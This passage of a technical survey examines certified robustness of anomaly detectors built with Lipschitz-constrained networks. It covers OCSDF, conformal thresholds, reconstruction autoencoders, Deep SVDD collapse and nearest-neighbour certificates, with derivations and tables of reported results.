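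Certified AUROC falls much faster than AUROC under attack as the perturbation grows. On MNIST, an attack of size 72/255 leaves about the same AUROC as the certificate guarantees at 16/255, and on CIFAR-10 the attack must reach 144/255 to lower AUROC that much. The main reason is probably that the certificate is calculated as if a change of size ε could move any score by ε. The average slope of the score in OCSDF's image networks rarely exceeds 0.3, so a typical small change moves the score by less than a third of ε. A stronger attack might narrow the gap by lowering the attacked AUROC, although Béthune and colleagues cite evidence that different attacks find much the same perturbations in networks trained with the HKR loss.

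The attacked and certified figures come from different training runs, which weakens the comparison. The attacked OCSDF figures come from a single, atypical run, in which the airplane detector has an AUROC of 80.1% under an attack of 8/255, while the average clean AUROC for airplanes is only 68.2%. For digit 1, the AUROC under an attack of 8/255 is 99.1%, below the certified average of 99.7%. If both figures came from the same network, they would disprove the certificate. Here, the gap could come from the use of different runs or from the scale of the MNIST radii. Attacking and certifying the same trained network would show which explanation is correct.

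### Tabular data

OCSDF's guarantee is most secure on tabular data, where its network has only dense layers, but Béthune and colleagues published no certified AUROC for tabular datasets. They compared OCSDF's clean AUROC with that of 14 other methods on 19 standard datasets. OCSDF's average rank was 7.1 out of 15. The isolation forest had the best average rank, 4.5, and Deep SVDD had 11.2.

The average again covers a wide range of results. OCSDF's AUROC ranked second on heart measurements (95.0%) and vowel sounds (94.7%), but last on a speech dataset with 400 features (46.0%). On one network-traffic dataset it averaged 67.5%, with a standard deviation of 37 points between runs, while the isolation forest reached 99.96%. The ranks also slightly overstate OCSDF's performance, because the researchers tried four margins on each dataset and reported the best result. An operator without labelled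 anomalies could not choose the margin that way.

In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a newer detector against 44 others on 47 tabular datasets, and it had the best overall AUROC. They also prove that its score is Lipschitz, but they don't constrain the network during training to a Lipschitz constant set in advance.

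### One threshold under attack

Suppose an operator has set τ so that 5% of normal inputs score above it. During an attack, any normal input that scores above τ − Lε could trigger an alarm, and such inputs may make up far more than 5% of normal inputs. Raising the threshold to τ + Lε keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, because an attacked normal input can exceed the new threshold only if its original score exceeded τ.

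The higher threshold makes anomalies easier to hide. The lowest score an attacker can give an anomaly is s(x) − Lε, and this exceeds τ + Lε only if

s(x) > τ + 2Lε.

With L = 1, ε = 0.25 and τ = 2.0, the raised threshold is 2.25 and detection is certain only above 2.5.

| Input | Score | Possible scores under attack | Result with the threshold at 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.9 | 1.65 to 2.15 | never a false alarm |
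| Anomaly | 2.1 | 1.85 to 2.35 | missed even without an attack |
| Anomaly | 2.4 | 2.15 to 2.65 | caught, but an attacker can hide it |
| Anomaly | 3.2 | 2.95 to 3.45 | always caught |

Without an attack, the original threshold of 2.0 would have caught all three anomalies. Protection against false alarms therefore causes missed detections even when no one attacks. If false alarms caused by an attacker do little harm, it is better to leave τ unchanged. An anomaly then needs a score above only τ + Lε for certain detection, and the one that scores 2.4 meets this requirement.

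These certified detection rates give the certified AUROC. It is the area under the curve that plots, for each possible τ, the share of anomalies that score above τ + 2Lε against the share of normal inputs that score above τ.

### Choosing the threshold from data

So far we have assumed that the false-alarm rate at τ is known, but in practice the operator has to estimate it from a limited number of normal inputs. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee, and *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes it for anomaly detectors. The operator picks a tolerated false-alarm rate α, sets aside n normal inputs not used in training, and sorts their scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With n = 99 and α = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score.

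The guarantee holds because a new normal input's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions that 99 sorted scores leave open, and only five of these are above the 95th score. The argument works for any detector, but it requires the new input and the stored ones to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which detects attacks in time-series data, uses α = 0.1% on readings taken every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. The guarantee covers only normal inputs and, as the paper acknowledges, does not show that attacks will score above the threshold.

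The 5% is an average over the sets of 99 inputs the operator might have collected. For about 45% of such sets, the detector's true false-alarm rate is above 5%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate at or below α with a chosen probability. To be at least 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%, an operator with 99 stored scores would have to use the second-highest score as the threshold.

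The argument fails under attack because altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with the stored ones. With a Lipschitz bound, however, an attack of size at most ε can raise a score by at most Lε, so adding Lε to the threshold preserves either guarantee against every such attack.

### Robust conformal prediction with Lipschitz networks

*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol et al., 2025) develops this idea for classifiers. A conformal classifier outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. It includes every label whose nonconformity score, a measure of how badly the label fits the input, is at or below a threshold computed as above. The paper's method, lip-rcp, subtracts Lε from every score, which is equivalent to adding Lε to the threshold, so an attack cannot push the true label out of the set. An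 anomaly detector is the special case with a single label, "normal", where an empty set means an alarm.

For a classifier, the guarantee requires a larger set of labels. Massena and colleagues used 1-Lipschitz networks, trained with a multi-class version of OCSDF's loss, and aimed for 90% coverage. At a Euclidean budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, close to OCSDF's 8/255, the sets contained 1.72 labels on average. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, they contained 111 at a budget of 0.02. The ImageNet sets included the true label 97.4% of the time, well above the target, which suggests that the bound is loose there.

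CAS, a competing method that averages scores over random noise, returned all thousand labels on ImageNet and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for lip-rcp. The two methods used different networks in that comparison. When both used the same network on CIFAR-10, lip-rcp still produced smaller sets (1.89 labels against 2.30) and finished in 10 seconds, compared with 2,615 seconds for CAS. The researchers did not tune the amount of noise for CAS, and tuning it might have improved the results.

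Their nonconformity score passes the network's output z through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4, so an attack that moves z by up to 1 moves the score by at most 0.25. For z = 4 the score is 0.982, and this bound allows it to fall to 0.732. Subtracting 1 from z before applying the sigmoid gives the true lower limit, 0.953. An operator whose detector reports a sigmoid score should therefore add Lε to the threshold on the raw score and then apply the sigmoid.

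Massena and colleagues also show how to audit an ordinary threshold without raising it. For a detector, the operator would collect a fresh set of normal inputs and measure the share that score above τ − Lε. After a correction for the limited sample, that share is an upper bound on the false-alarm rate under attack. The bound holds for all values of ε at once, so the operator does not have to choose a budget beforehand. The inputs must not have been used to set the threshold. Massena and colleagues found that similar bounds in two earlier papers were derived from such reused data, which invalidates the guarantee.

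An attacker who can alter the stored inputs can move the threshold. A Lipschitz score also limits this movement: changes of size ε to the stored inputs move the threshold by at most Lε, and usually by much less if the attacker reaches only a few of them. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 4,750 stored images, guarding against changes of size 0.25 to any 50 of them increased the average prediction set from 2.07 to 2.19 labels. This does not protect the network, which an attacker could still corrupt during training.

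These guarantees cover only Euclidean perturbations, which are a poor model of attacks on network traffic, where an attacker can change some features freely and others not at all. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) therefore computes its score only from features that the attack leaves unchanged. Because the attack does not change the score, the threshold needs no allowance for perturbations. However, the method identifies those features empirically, so its guarantee fails if an attacker finds a way to change one of them.

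## Reconstruction detectors and the identity term in their score

OCSDF's network outputs its score directly, so the score has the same Lipschitz constant as the network. Reconstruction detectors instead compare the input x with the output g(x) of an autoencoder. Usually an encoder compresses x into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. The score is the distance between the input and its reconstruction:

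s(x) = ‖x − g(x)‖.

Reconstruction detectors rely on the assumption that a network trained only on normal data will reproduce anomalies poorly. The input x enters the score directly, like the identity term in a residual block, and loosens the Lipschitz bound in the same way.

### The bound 1 + L

Let g be L-Lipschitz. The lengths of two vectors differ by at most the length of their difference, so

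|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ‖(x − y) − (g(x) − g(y))‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖.

The score is therefore (1 + L)-Lipschitz. L cannot be very small, because the network must still reproduce normal data. If g reproduces two different normal points x and y exactly, then ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ = ‖x − y‖, so L is at least 1 and the bound 1 + L is at least 2. Allowing some reconstruction error lowers this minimum only a little. For example, if two normal images are 10 apart and g reproduces each with an error of 0.5, their reconstructions are at least 9 apart, so L is at least 0.9 and the bound is at least 1.9.

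The score's true Lipschitz constant can be lower than the bound. Suppose the normal data are the non-negative numbers. The autoencoders g(x) = |x| and g(x) = ReLU(x) are both 1-Lipschitz and reproduce every normal number exactly. For x = −3, the first gives a score of 6 and the second a score of 3. On the negative numbers, the slope of the first score has magnitude 2, which equals the bound, while the slope of the second has magnitude 1.

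ReLU does better here because it is a projection, which sends every input to the nearest normal point. If g projects onto a convex set, s(x) is the distance from x to that set, which is 1-Lipschitz for the same reason as the signed distance function. The distance is also 1-Lipschitz when the set is not convex. For example, if the only normal readings are −1 and 1, the distance to the nearest one is 1-Lipschitz, even though the nearest-point map jumps at 0 and has no finite L.

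For a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.4/2 = 0.2 with a constant of 2, and 0.4 with a constant of 1. An operator can claim the larger radius only with a proof that the trained network's score has a constant of 1. One way to get such a proof is to build the property into the architecture. If

g(x) = Wᵀσ(Wx + b)/‖W‖₂²,

where σ is ReLU, then x − g(x) is a convex potential layer with half the maximum step size. The eigenvalues of its Jacobian lie between 0 and 1, so the score is 1-Lipschitz for any weights. However, this autoencoder has only one hidden layer and uses the same matrix to encode and decode, which restricts what it can reproduce.

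### Squared and averaged errors

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, describe the mean squared error as the usual score. Squaring removes the global Lipschitz constant. Let K be the constant of the unsquared score s, and let the perturbation δ have size at most ε. Then

s(x + δ)² − s(x)² = (s(x + δ) − s(x)) (s(x + δ) + s(x)).

The first factor is at most Kε in size and the second at most 2s(x) + Kε, so the squared score changes by at most

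2s(x)Kε + K²ε².

This allowance grows with s(x), so no single constant works for all inputs. A constant exists if the inputs are confined to a bounded region, but the largest score in the region determines it, so it is too large for most inputs.

In the example above, squaring turns the score of 0.9 into 0.81 and the threshold of 0.5 into 0.25, which leaves a margin of 0.56. With K = 2, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.135, compared with 0.2 for the unsquared score. The radius is smaller because the formula uses a plus sign that is needed only when the score rises. A score can fall by at most 2s(x)Kε − K²ε² (as long as Kε ≤ s(x)), and using this limit brings the radius back to 0.2. Taking the square root of both the score and the threshold and certifying the unsquared distance is simpler, and it leaves every alarm unchanged.

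Using the root mean squared error over d numbers instead of s(x) leaves the certified radius unchanged. This error is s(x)/√d, so its Lipschitz constant is K/√d, and the margin shrinks by the same factor. For the mean absolute error, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at most (1 + L)/√d, because x − g(x) is (1 + L)-Lipschitz and the absolute values of d numbers sum to at most √d times their Euclidean length.

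### Low errors far from the normal data

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the score can rise away from the normal data, but it does not guarantee that the score rises. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, finds the flat subspace that best fits the data and reconstructs every input as the nearest point in it. Bouman and Heskes prove that, with PCA, there are points with zero reconstruction error at any distance from the training data.

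PCA reconstructs points by projecting them onto a convex set, so its score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the best value in the previous examples. Suppose the normal data are the points (t, t) with t between 0 and 1, and PCA finds the diagonal line through them. The point (100, 100) is far from the normal data, but its score is 0 because it lies on that line. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies it as normal, and this wrong classification has a valid certified radius of 0.5.

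Bouman and Heskes prove the same for linear autoencoders with the best fit. ReLU networks can behave similarly, because beyond the edge of the data their units may stop switching on and off, which leaves a linear network. Sigmoid units level off, so distant points are less of a problem. But Bouman and Heskes trained a sigmoid autoencoder on two separate clusters, and it reproduced points in a strip between them better than many normal points.

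They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a code of two numbers on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7. To look for images that wrongly received low scores, they decoded codes from a grid and fed the images back into the autoencoder. One code outside the range of the training data produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. With a second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61. The researchers call these mean squared errors, but pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a mean squared error above 1, so the figures are probably sums over the pixels.

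The failure appeared in some runs but not others, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs, a region of low error disappeared after one pass through the data and returned after the next. One such region contained slanted 1s, which are arguably normal. If a search like this finds no failure, that does not prove the detector has none.

### Intervals that limit what the decoder can reproduce

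Ruling out low scores far from the data requires a lower bound on the detector's reconstruction error. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data*, Diop and Plantevit (2026) derive one for their autoencoder DIFFINT, which handles tables of numerical features. They rescale every feature to the range from −1 to 1. Each of 200 units learns an interval for every feature, and these intervals form a box. A point's membership in an interval is close to 1 well inside it and falls smoothly towards 0 outside, over a width set by a temperature T = 0.1. Each unit multiplies its memberships over all features. The code c(x) is the list of these 200 products divided by their sum, so its entries add up to 1. A small decoder h turns the code into a reconstruction, and the score is the mean absolute error.

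The theorem concerns points far outside the boxes. A feature is active if its interval excludes some of the normal data. In every active feature, the point must lie beyond the intervals of all the units, on the same side and by at least a margin η. All the products then shrink by roughly the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the code comes close to a fixed code c₀. The decoder therefore returns almost the same output, h(c₀), for every such point. If the decoder is L-Lipschitz and κ bounds the distance between c(x) and c₀, the mean absolute error is at least

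‖x − h(c₀)‖₁/d − Lκ/√d,

where d is the number of features. This is a lower bound on the score of a point outside the intervals. It contains no perturbation budget and does not limit how far an attack can move the score. An attacked anomaly keeps this protection only if it still satisfies the theorem's condition after the attack.

The default decoder has no enforced Lipschitz constant. For the certified variant, Diop and Plantevit apply spectral normalization to the decoder and remove a layer that rescales its hidden values. They report a bound of 1.03 to 1.08 on the resulting decoder's Lipschitz constant, although one of their runs has 1.01. The table shows the AUROC on the six datasets they tested.

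| Dataset | Default decoder | Certified decoder | Decoder bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 89.1% | 74.4% | 1.05 |
| WBC | 93.0% | 90.3% | 1.03 |
| Ionosphere | 95.3% | 82.8% | 1.04 |
| Pima | 69.6% | 68.6% | 1.04 |
| Cardio | 97.6% | 95.5% | 1.06 |
| Satimage-2 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 1.07 |
| Mean | 90.8% | 85.1% | 1.05 |

The mean falls by 5.7 points, mostly because of Glass and Ionosphere. The Glass figure is uncertain because the dataset has only nine anomalies. Without Glass, the mean falls by 3.9 points. All of DIFFINT's main results come from the default decoder. With that decoder, it had the best average rank of 23 methods on 48 datasets, although its lead over the next six was not statistically significant.

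The theorem's condition may hold for few real anomalies. Diop and Plantevit counted the test anomalies that lie outside every active interval of at least one unit, which is a weaker requirement than lying outside the intervals of all units. The share was 100% on Glass, 10% on Ionosphere and 0% on Cardio, where a unit has about 18 active features. The inequality still held for every tested point outside all the boxes, but the theorem does not explain why it holds where the condition fails. An anomaly with only a few abnormal features weakens the units whose intervals it violates. At η = 0.2, three features outside their intervals cut a unit's product to at most 0.0017. But the researchers acknowledge that this implies no lower bound on the error.

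### From the decoder's constant to the score's

The bound on the Lipschitz constant of DIFFINT's score is large even though the decoder's bound is near 1, because the input first passes through the encoder. Diop and Plantevit prove that the encoder's constant is at most 200d/T, which is 42,000 for Cardio's 21 features. After including the decoder's 1.06, the identity term and the division by √21, the score's constant is at most about 9,700. A score 0.1 from the threshold would then have a certified radius of about 0.00001, on features that range from −1 to 1.

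The encoder has a much tighter bound. The logarithm of a membership has a slope of at most 1/T in its feature, so a small step of length t changes the logarithm of each unit's product by at most t√d/T. The code's entries are weights that add up to 1, so the code moves by at most the weighted standard deviation of these changes, which is also at most t√d/T. The encoder's constant is therefore at most √d/T, or 46 on Cardio, and the score's constant is at most 10.8. The same margin of 0.1 now gives a radius of 0.009. This is still small, but it is a valid certificate against perturbations, which Diop and Plantevit do not provide.

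The code also limits the reconstructions more directly. Its entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so any two codes are at most √2 apart. With a decoder bound of 1.06, any two reconstructions are then at most 1.5 apart, while opposite corners of Cardio's feature range are 9.2 apart. The certified variant therefore cannot reproduce points throughout that range, whether or not they satisfy the theorem's condition. The same limit applies to normal data, so if two normal records are 3 apart, their Euclidean reconstruction errors add up to at least 1.5. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, although removing the rescaling layer could also have contributed.

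### Noise that the autoencoder must preserve

An image autoencoder faces the same conflict between reproducing normal detail and removing defects. Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, train their filtering autoencoder to do both. They paste pieces of foreign texture into a normal image x to make a damaged copy x̂. They then add the same Gaussian noise n, with standard deviation σ, to the damaged copy and to the target, and minimize the average of

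‖g(x̂ + n) − (x + n)‖².

The network has to remove the foreign texture but keep the noise. For small noise, g(x̂ + n) is approximately g(x̂) + Jn, where J is the Jacobian of g at x̂. The error is then (g(x̂) − x) + (J − I)n, and its average squared length is

‖g(x̂) − x‖² + σ²‖J − I‖²_F.

The noise therefore acts as a penalty that pulls the Jacobian towards the identity matrix I. The full expansion also has a curvature term, which is zero where the network is linear. In ordinary noise training, where the target stays clean, Bishop showed in 1995 that the penalty is σ²‖J‖²_F, which pulls the Jacobian towards zero and so works against accurate reconstruction.

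This penalty matters for robustness because I − J is the Jacobian of x − g(x), the vector whose length is the score. If J equals I throughout a neighbourhood of an input, small perturbations there don't change the score, though the bound 1 + L still allows a slope of 2. But if J were I everywhere, g would only add a constant to its input, and every image would get the same score. The repair task prevents this because the network must change damaged images and leave normal ones unchanged.

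Like LAD's penalty, this penalty sets no hard limit on the slope, so it gives no certified radius. On clean MVTec AD images, the filtering autoencoder has an AUROC of 99.9% for finding defective images and 99.4% for locating the defective pixels. Bauer and Müller attribute most of this performance to the artificial damage. Adding the noise improved pixel-level results by 0.01 to 1.45 points and made them vary less between runs. They report no tests against attacks.

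### Projection onto the normal data

In *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection*, Bauer (2026) interprets this kind of repair as an approximate projection onto the set M of normal images. The central requirement is that g(x) = x for every normal image and no other input, which rules out the perfectly reconstructed distant points that Bouman and Heskes found. Bauer argues that neither a small code nor a penalty on the Jacobian is enough to ensure this. Training on artificially damaged images encourages it, because it gives the network inputs that it must not reproduce. With enough capacity, the ideal network leaves intact pixels unchanged and fills a damaged region with the average of all normal contents that fit its surroundings.

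Bauer also argues that training with pasted textures of varying opacity makes the network a contraction towards M. This means that for some ρ between 0 and 1,

dist(g(x), M) ≤ ρ dist(x, M),

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of M. By the triangle inequality, dist(x, M) is at most s(x) + dist(g(x), M), which gives

s(x) ≥ (1 − ρ) dist(x, M).

This lower bound would make the score rise with distance from the normal data. It would also limit how much a perturbation could lower an anomaly's score. A perturbation of size ε can bring an anomaly at distance D no closer than D − ε, so its score stays at or above (1 − ρ)(D − ε). With ρ = 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the detector would catch every anomaly more than 1.2 from the normal data. Preventing false alarms would still require an upper bound on the slope. To use the guarantee, an operator would need a proven value of ρ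 for the trained network, which measurements on a sample of images cannot provide.

The projection that Bauer considers ideal can be unstable. It changes as few pixels as possible, regardless of how much each one changes, so that the changed pixels mark the defect. Suppose normal images have five pixels of equal brightness, and the input has three black pixels (0) and two white ones (1). The projection turns the two white pixels black, which gives a score of √2 ≈ 1.41. If an attacker changes two of the black pixels to 0.001 and 0.002, the two white pixels become the largest group of equal values. The projection then turns the other three pixels white, and the score jumps to about 1.73. This score has no finite Lipschitz constant, while the distance to the nearest normal image would change by at most 0.0023. Bauer acknowledges that the ideal projection is not smooth and expects a trained autoencoder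 to learn a smoother approximation, but that approximation's Lipschitz constant could still be large.

On clean images, Bauer's projecting autoencoder reaches an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 98.5% on VisA. An ordinary autoencoder without repair training reaches 63.0% and 54.9%. Both detectors compare input and output with the structural similarity index, which measures agreement in local brightness, contrast and pattern. Applying the bound 1 + L to such a score would also require a Lipschitz bound for the index.

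Bauer's method does not cover logical anomalies, in which every part looks normal but the arrangement is wrong. If a package contains an extra screw and every screw is flawless, the autoencoder may reproduce the whole image and give it a score near zero.

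## Detectors that measure distance in a learned feature space

Some detectors pass the input x through a network φ and measure the distance between its features φ(x) and a reference point that represents normal data. The reference point is fixed after training and does not change with x, so the score's Lipschitz constant is at most that of φ. In a reconstruction detector, the input also enters the score directly, which adds 1 to the Lipschitz bound.

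### Deep SVDD and its certificate

Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), trains φ to map normal data close to a chosen centre c. Its one-class version minimizes

(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W‖²_F.

The first sum runs over the n training inputs. The second runs over the network's weight matrices and keeps the weights small. The anomaly score is s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖. A soft-boundary version also learns a radius R, lets some training inputs map to points farther than R from c, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds R.

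If φ is L-Lipschitz, the triangle inequality gives

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖.

The detector accepts inputs whose features lie within a distance τ of c. If the features of x are a distance r from the surface of this sphere, inside or outside, no perturbation of x smaller than r/L can change the detector's decision.

Suppose c = (1, 1), τ = 0.5 and φ(x) = (1.54, 1.72). The features are 0.9 from the centre, so the detector raises an alarm with a margin of 0.4. If L = 1, the certified radius is 0.4, twice the radius certified by the bound 1 + L for a reconstruction detector with the same score and threshold. If L = 50, the radius is 0.008. When a detector reports the squared distance, the operator should take the square root before computing the margin, as with squared reconstruction errors.

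### Collapse

The training loss decreases as features get closer to c, but nothing in it keeps anomalies away from c. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the simplest example of what can result. If all the weights are zero, every input has the same output, and if that output equals c, the loss is at its minimum. Zero weights also minimize the second term of the loss.

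A network that has collapsed in this way has L = 0, so no perturbation can change a decision. But it gives every input a score of 0, so its AUROC is 50%. An upper bound on L cannot prevent collapse, because a constant map satisfies every such bound. In their 2020 review, Ruff and colleagues call how to prevent collapse a recurring question for detectors of this type.

The original design restricts the network. Wickes (2024), in *Surveying the effects of Lipschitz continuity on the Robustness of Anomaly Detection*, an unrefereed bachelor thesis from the Technical University of Dortmund, explains the reasons:

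- The centre is fixed before training, usually at the average output of the initial network. If training could move c, it could set all the weights to zero and put c at the resulting output.
- The layers have no biases, because a layer with zero weights and a bias of c outputs c for every input.
- The activations are unbounded. If one input number is always positive, a large weight on it drives a sigmoid close to 1 for every input, and the next layer can use that constant as a bias.

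With ReLU activations, these restrictions rule out an exact collapse. Doubling the input of a ReLU network without biases doubles its features, so the network cannot output the same non-zero c for every possible input. It can still output c for every image that occurs in practice. For example, if every photograph of a part has a white corner pixel of value 1, the network can multiply c by that pixel and ignore the other pixels. All the photographs then get a score of 0, whether or not the part is intact.

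Orthogonal layers with GroupSort activations prevent φ from being constant if no layer has more outputs than inputs, because each feature then has a slope of exactly 1 in some direction at almost every input. However, the features may still vary only in directions where anomalies do not differ from normal data.

A residual network whose branches each have a Lipschitz constant below 1 can shrink distances only by a bounded factor. This also rules out collapse, but it limits how tightly φ can gather the normal data. If two normal inputs are 10 apart and φ shrinks no distance by more than half, their features are at least 5 apart. At least one of the inputs then has a score of 2.5 or more, so the threshold must be at least 2.5 for the detector to accept both.

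Changing the loss is another option. Wickes mentions two proposals by Chong and colleagues. One injects random noise during training, and the other penalizes the network when its outputs vary too little within a batch. OCSDF trains on artificial negatives as well as normal examples, and a constant score cannot satisfy its hinge term for both.

Even partial collapse weakens a certificate that uses the architecture's built-in Lipschitz constant of 1, because the margin shrinks while the constant it is divided by stays the same. If training pulls all features ten times closer to c and the operator lowers the threshold to match, the certified radius drops from 0.4 to 0.04. Computing new bounds from the trained weights can recover the difference only if the layers' norms have shrunk too.

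### Distance to stored examples

A single centre suits normal data that form one group. A nearest-neighbour detector instead stores the features of many normal examples and uses the distance to the closest one as its score. For a feature vector v and a stored set A, this distance is

d(v, A) = the smallest ‖v − a‖ over all a in A.

To see that it is 1-Lipschitz, take two vectors v and w, and let a be the stored example closest to w. Then

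d(v, A) ≤ ‖v − a‖ ≤ ‖v − w‖ + ‖w − a‖ = ‖v − w‖ + d(w, A).

Swapping v and w gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two distances differ by at most ‖v − w‖. The argument does not depend on the number or arrangement of the stored examples. The distance to the k-th nearest example and the average distance to the k nearest are also 1-Lipschitz. When the features come from an L-Lipschitz network, each score is L-Lipschitz, and the certified radius is again |s(x) − τ|/L.

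PatchCore compares the features of image patches with stored features of normal patches, and it failed almost completely under the PGD attack. The distance to the stored features can change by no more than the features themselves change, so the weakness probably lies mainly in the feature network.

A detector can also store raw images, without any network, and score an input by its Euclidean distance to the nearest one. L is then 1, so the certificate is valid without training, and the detector cannot collapse. For alarms, the certified radius is exact, because an attacker who moves the input straight towards its nearest stored image lowers the score by the full length of the move. The drawback, as with OCSDF on photographs, is that the detector relies on pixel distance.

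### An early nearest-neighbour certificate

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) published a certificate of this kind for a classifier in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. They trained an autoencoder with a 1-Lipschitz encoder on MNIST, stored the encoder's features for the training images, and gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in feature space. Let m(x) be the distance to the nearest example of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest example of the correct class. A perturbation of size ε can shorten the first distance and lengthen the second by up to ε each, so the certified radius is m(x)/2. A detector that compares one distance with a fixed threshold does not need to halve its margin, because the perturbation can change only that distance.

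The researchers computed the certificate from the raw pixels and from four layers of the encoder. The last two columns give the share of test images that keep their label under any perturbation of the stated Euclidean size.

| Features | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.8% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First layer | 97.0% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
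| Second layer | 97.2% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.5% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Deeper features improved accuracy by less than a percentage point and cut the average certified radius by more than half. Sitawarin and Wagner explain that the layers do not fully preserve lengths, so distances between classes shrink through the network while the certificate still assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1. This is the same loss as in partial collapse. An attack on the first-layer version needed perturbations of 1.82 on average, about twice the average certified radius. The researchers attribute the gap to both the loose bound and the imperfect attack.

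They did not test an anomaly detector. Their training loss included a term that pushed images with different labels apart at the bottleneck. A detector trained only on normal data has no such labels and cannot use this term, so its distances could shrink more.

### Prototypes with a penalized constant

A prototype classifier stores one or a few typical examples per class instead of the whole training set. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves the general form of the rule used above. If a decision is stable within a radius r in feature space and φ is L-Lipschitz around x, the decision is stable within r/L in input space. The paper sets r to half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the nearest correct one.

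Their training method does not enforce L. For each training image x, it adds Gaussian noise to obtain a neighbour y and penalizes the network by

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²).

With a target Lipschitz constant of L = 0.032, the trained networks exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST and 95% for CIFAR-10. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the true constant is at least that large. A feature-space radius of 0.032 would give an input radius of 1.0 at the target constant, but it gives at most 0.4 when the constant is at least 0.081. Khan and colleagues therefore state that r/L is not a certified radius for their networks and that their robustness results are empirical.

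These results also come from classifiers. On MNIST, the penalized prototype model kept about 53% accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, while all the models without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty did not help against a different attack, which searches for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the label. That attack needed an average change of 0.194 with or without the penalty. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images from 79.2% to 76.5%.

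In an experiment relevant to collapse, Khan and colleagues lowered the target to L = 0, which penalizes any difference between the features of x and y, and the networks still classified well. They suggest that the classification loss keeps the classes apart and so opposes the penalty. Deep SVDD has no opposing term. Its loss already pulls the features together, and a penalty on steep slopes would do the same.

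### Three detectors rebuilt with Lipschitz layers

Wickes compared ordinary and Lipschitz versions of a convolutional autoencoder, both versions of Deep SVDD, and AnoGAN, a detector based on an image generator. He used MNIST and CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. He took the Lipschitz layers from the same library as OCSDF's and chose a Lipschitz constant for the whole network instead of using the usual 1.

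To choose this constant, he first tried seven values with the digit 0 and with airplanes as the normal class. The table gives the AUROC for the digit 0, averaged over three runs.

| Lipschitz constant | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | Deep SVDD, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 29.2% | 56.1% |
| 1 | 83.9% | 30.5% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 29.1% | 52.7% |
| 5 | 92.5% | 77.0% | 82.5% |
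| 10 | 84.9% | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 98.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 96.8% |

Deep SVDD fails at Lipschitz constants of 2 and below, which Wickes attributes to the position of the centre. In the Lipschitz versions, he set each coordinate of the centre to 1 or −1 because the initial outputs of a constrained network might be a poor guide to where the features would end up. For the 32 features of the MNIST network, this centre is √32 ≈ 5.7 from the origin.

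His measurements support this explanation. A network without biases maps a black image to the origin, and a small constant limits how far from the origin other images can land. At a constant of 2, the largest stretch he measured between two test images in the soft-boundary version was 0.145. At that rate, even a white image, which has a Euclidean length of 28, would land only about 4 from the origin. Normal images could not reach the centre, and the score would depend mostly on the size of the network's response to an image.

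The main experiment treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal. For MNIST, the constants were 2 for the autoencoder, 50 for Deep SVDD and 1 for AnoGAN. For CIFAR-10, they were 10, 100 and 2, respectively. The table gives the mean AUROC over the ten classes.

| Detector | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Lipschitz | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.4% | 84.5% | 55.4% | 64.4% |
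| Deep SVDD, soft-boundary | 93.9% | 91.8% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Deep SVDD, one-class | 93.9% | 89.4% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
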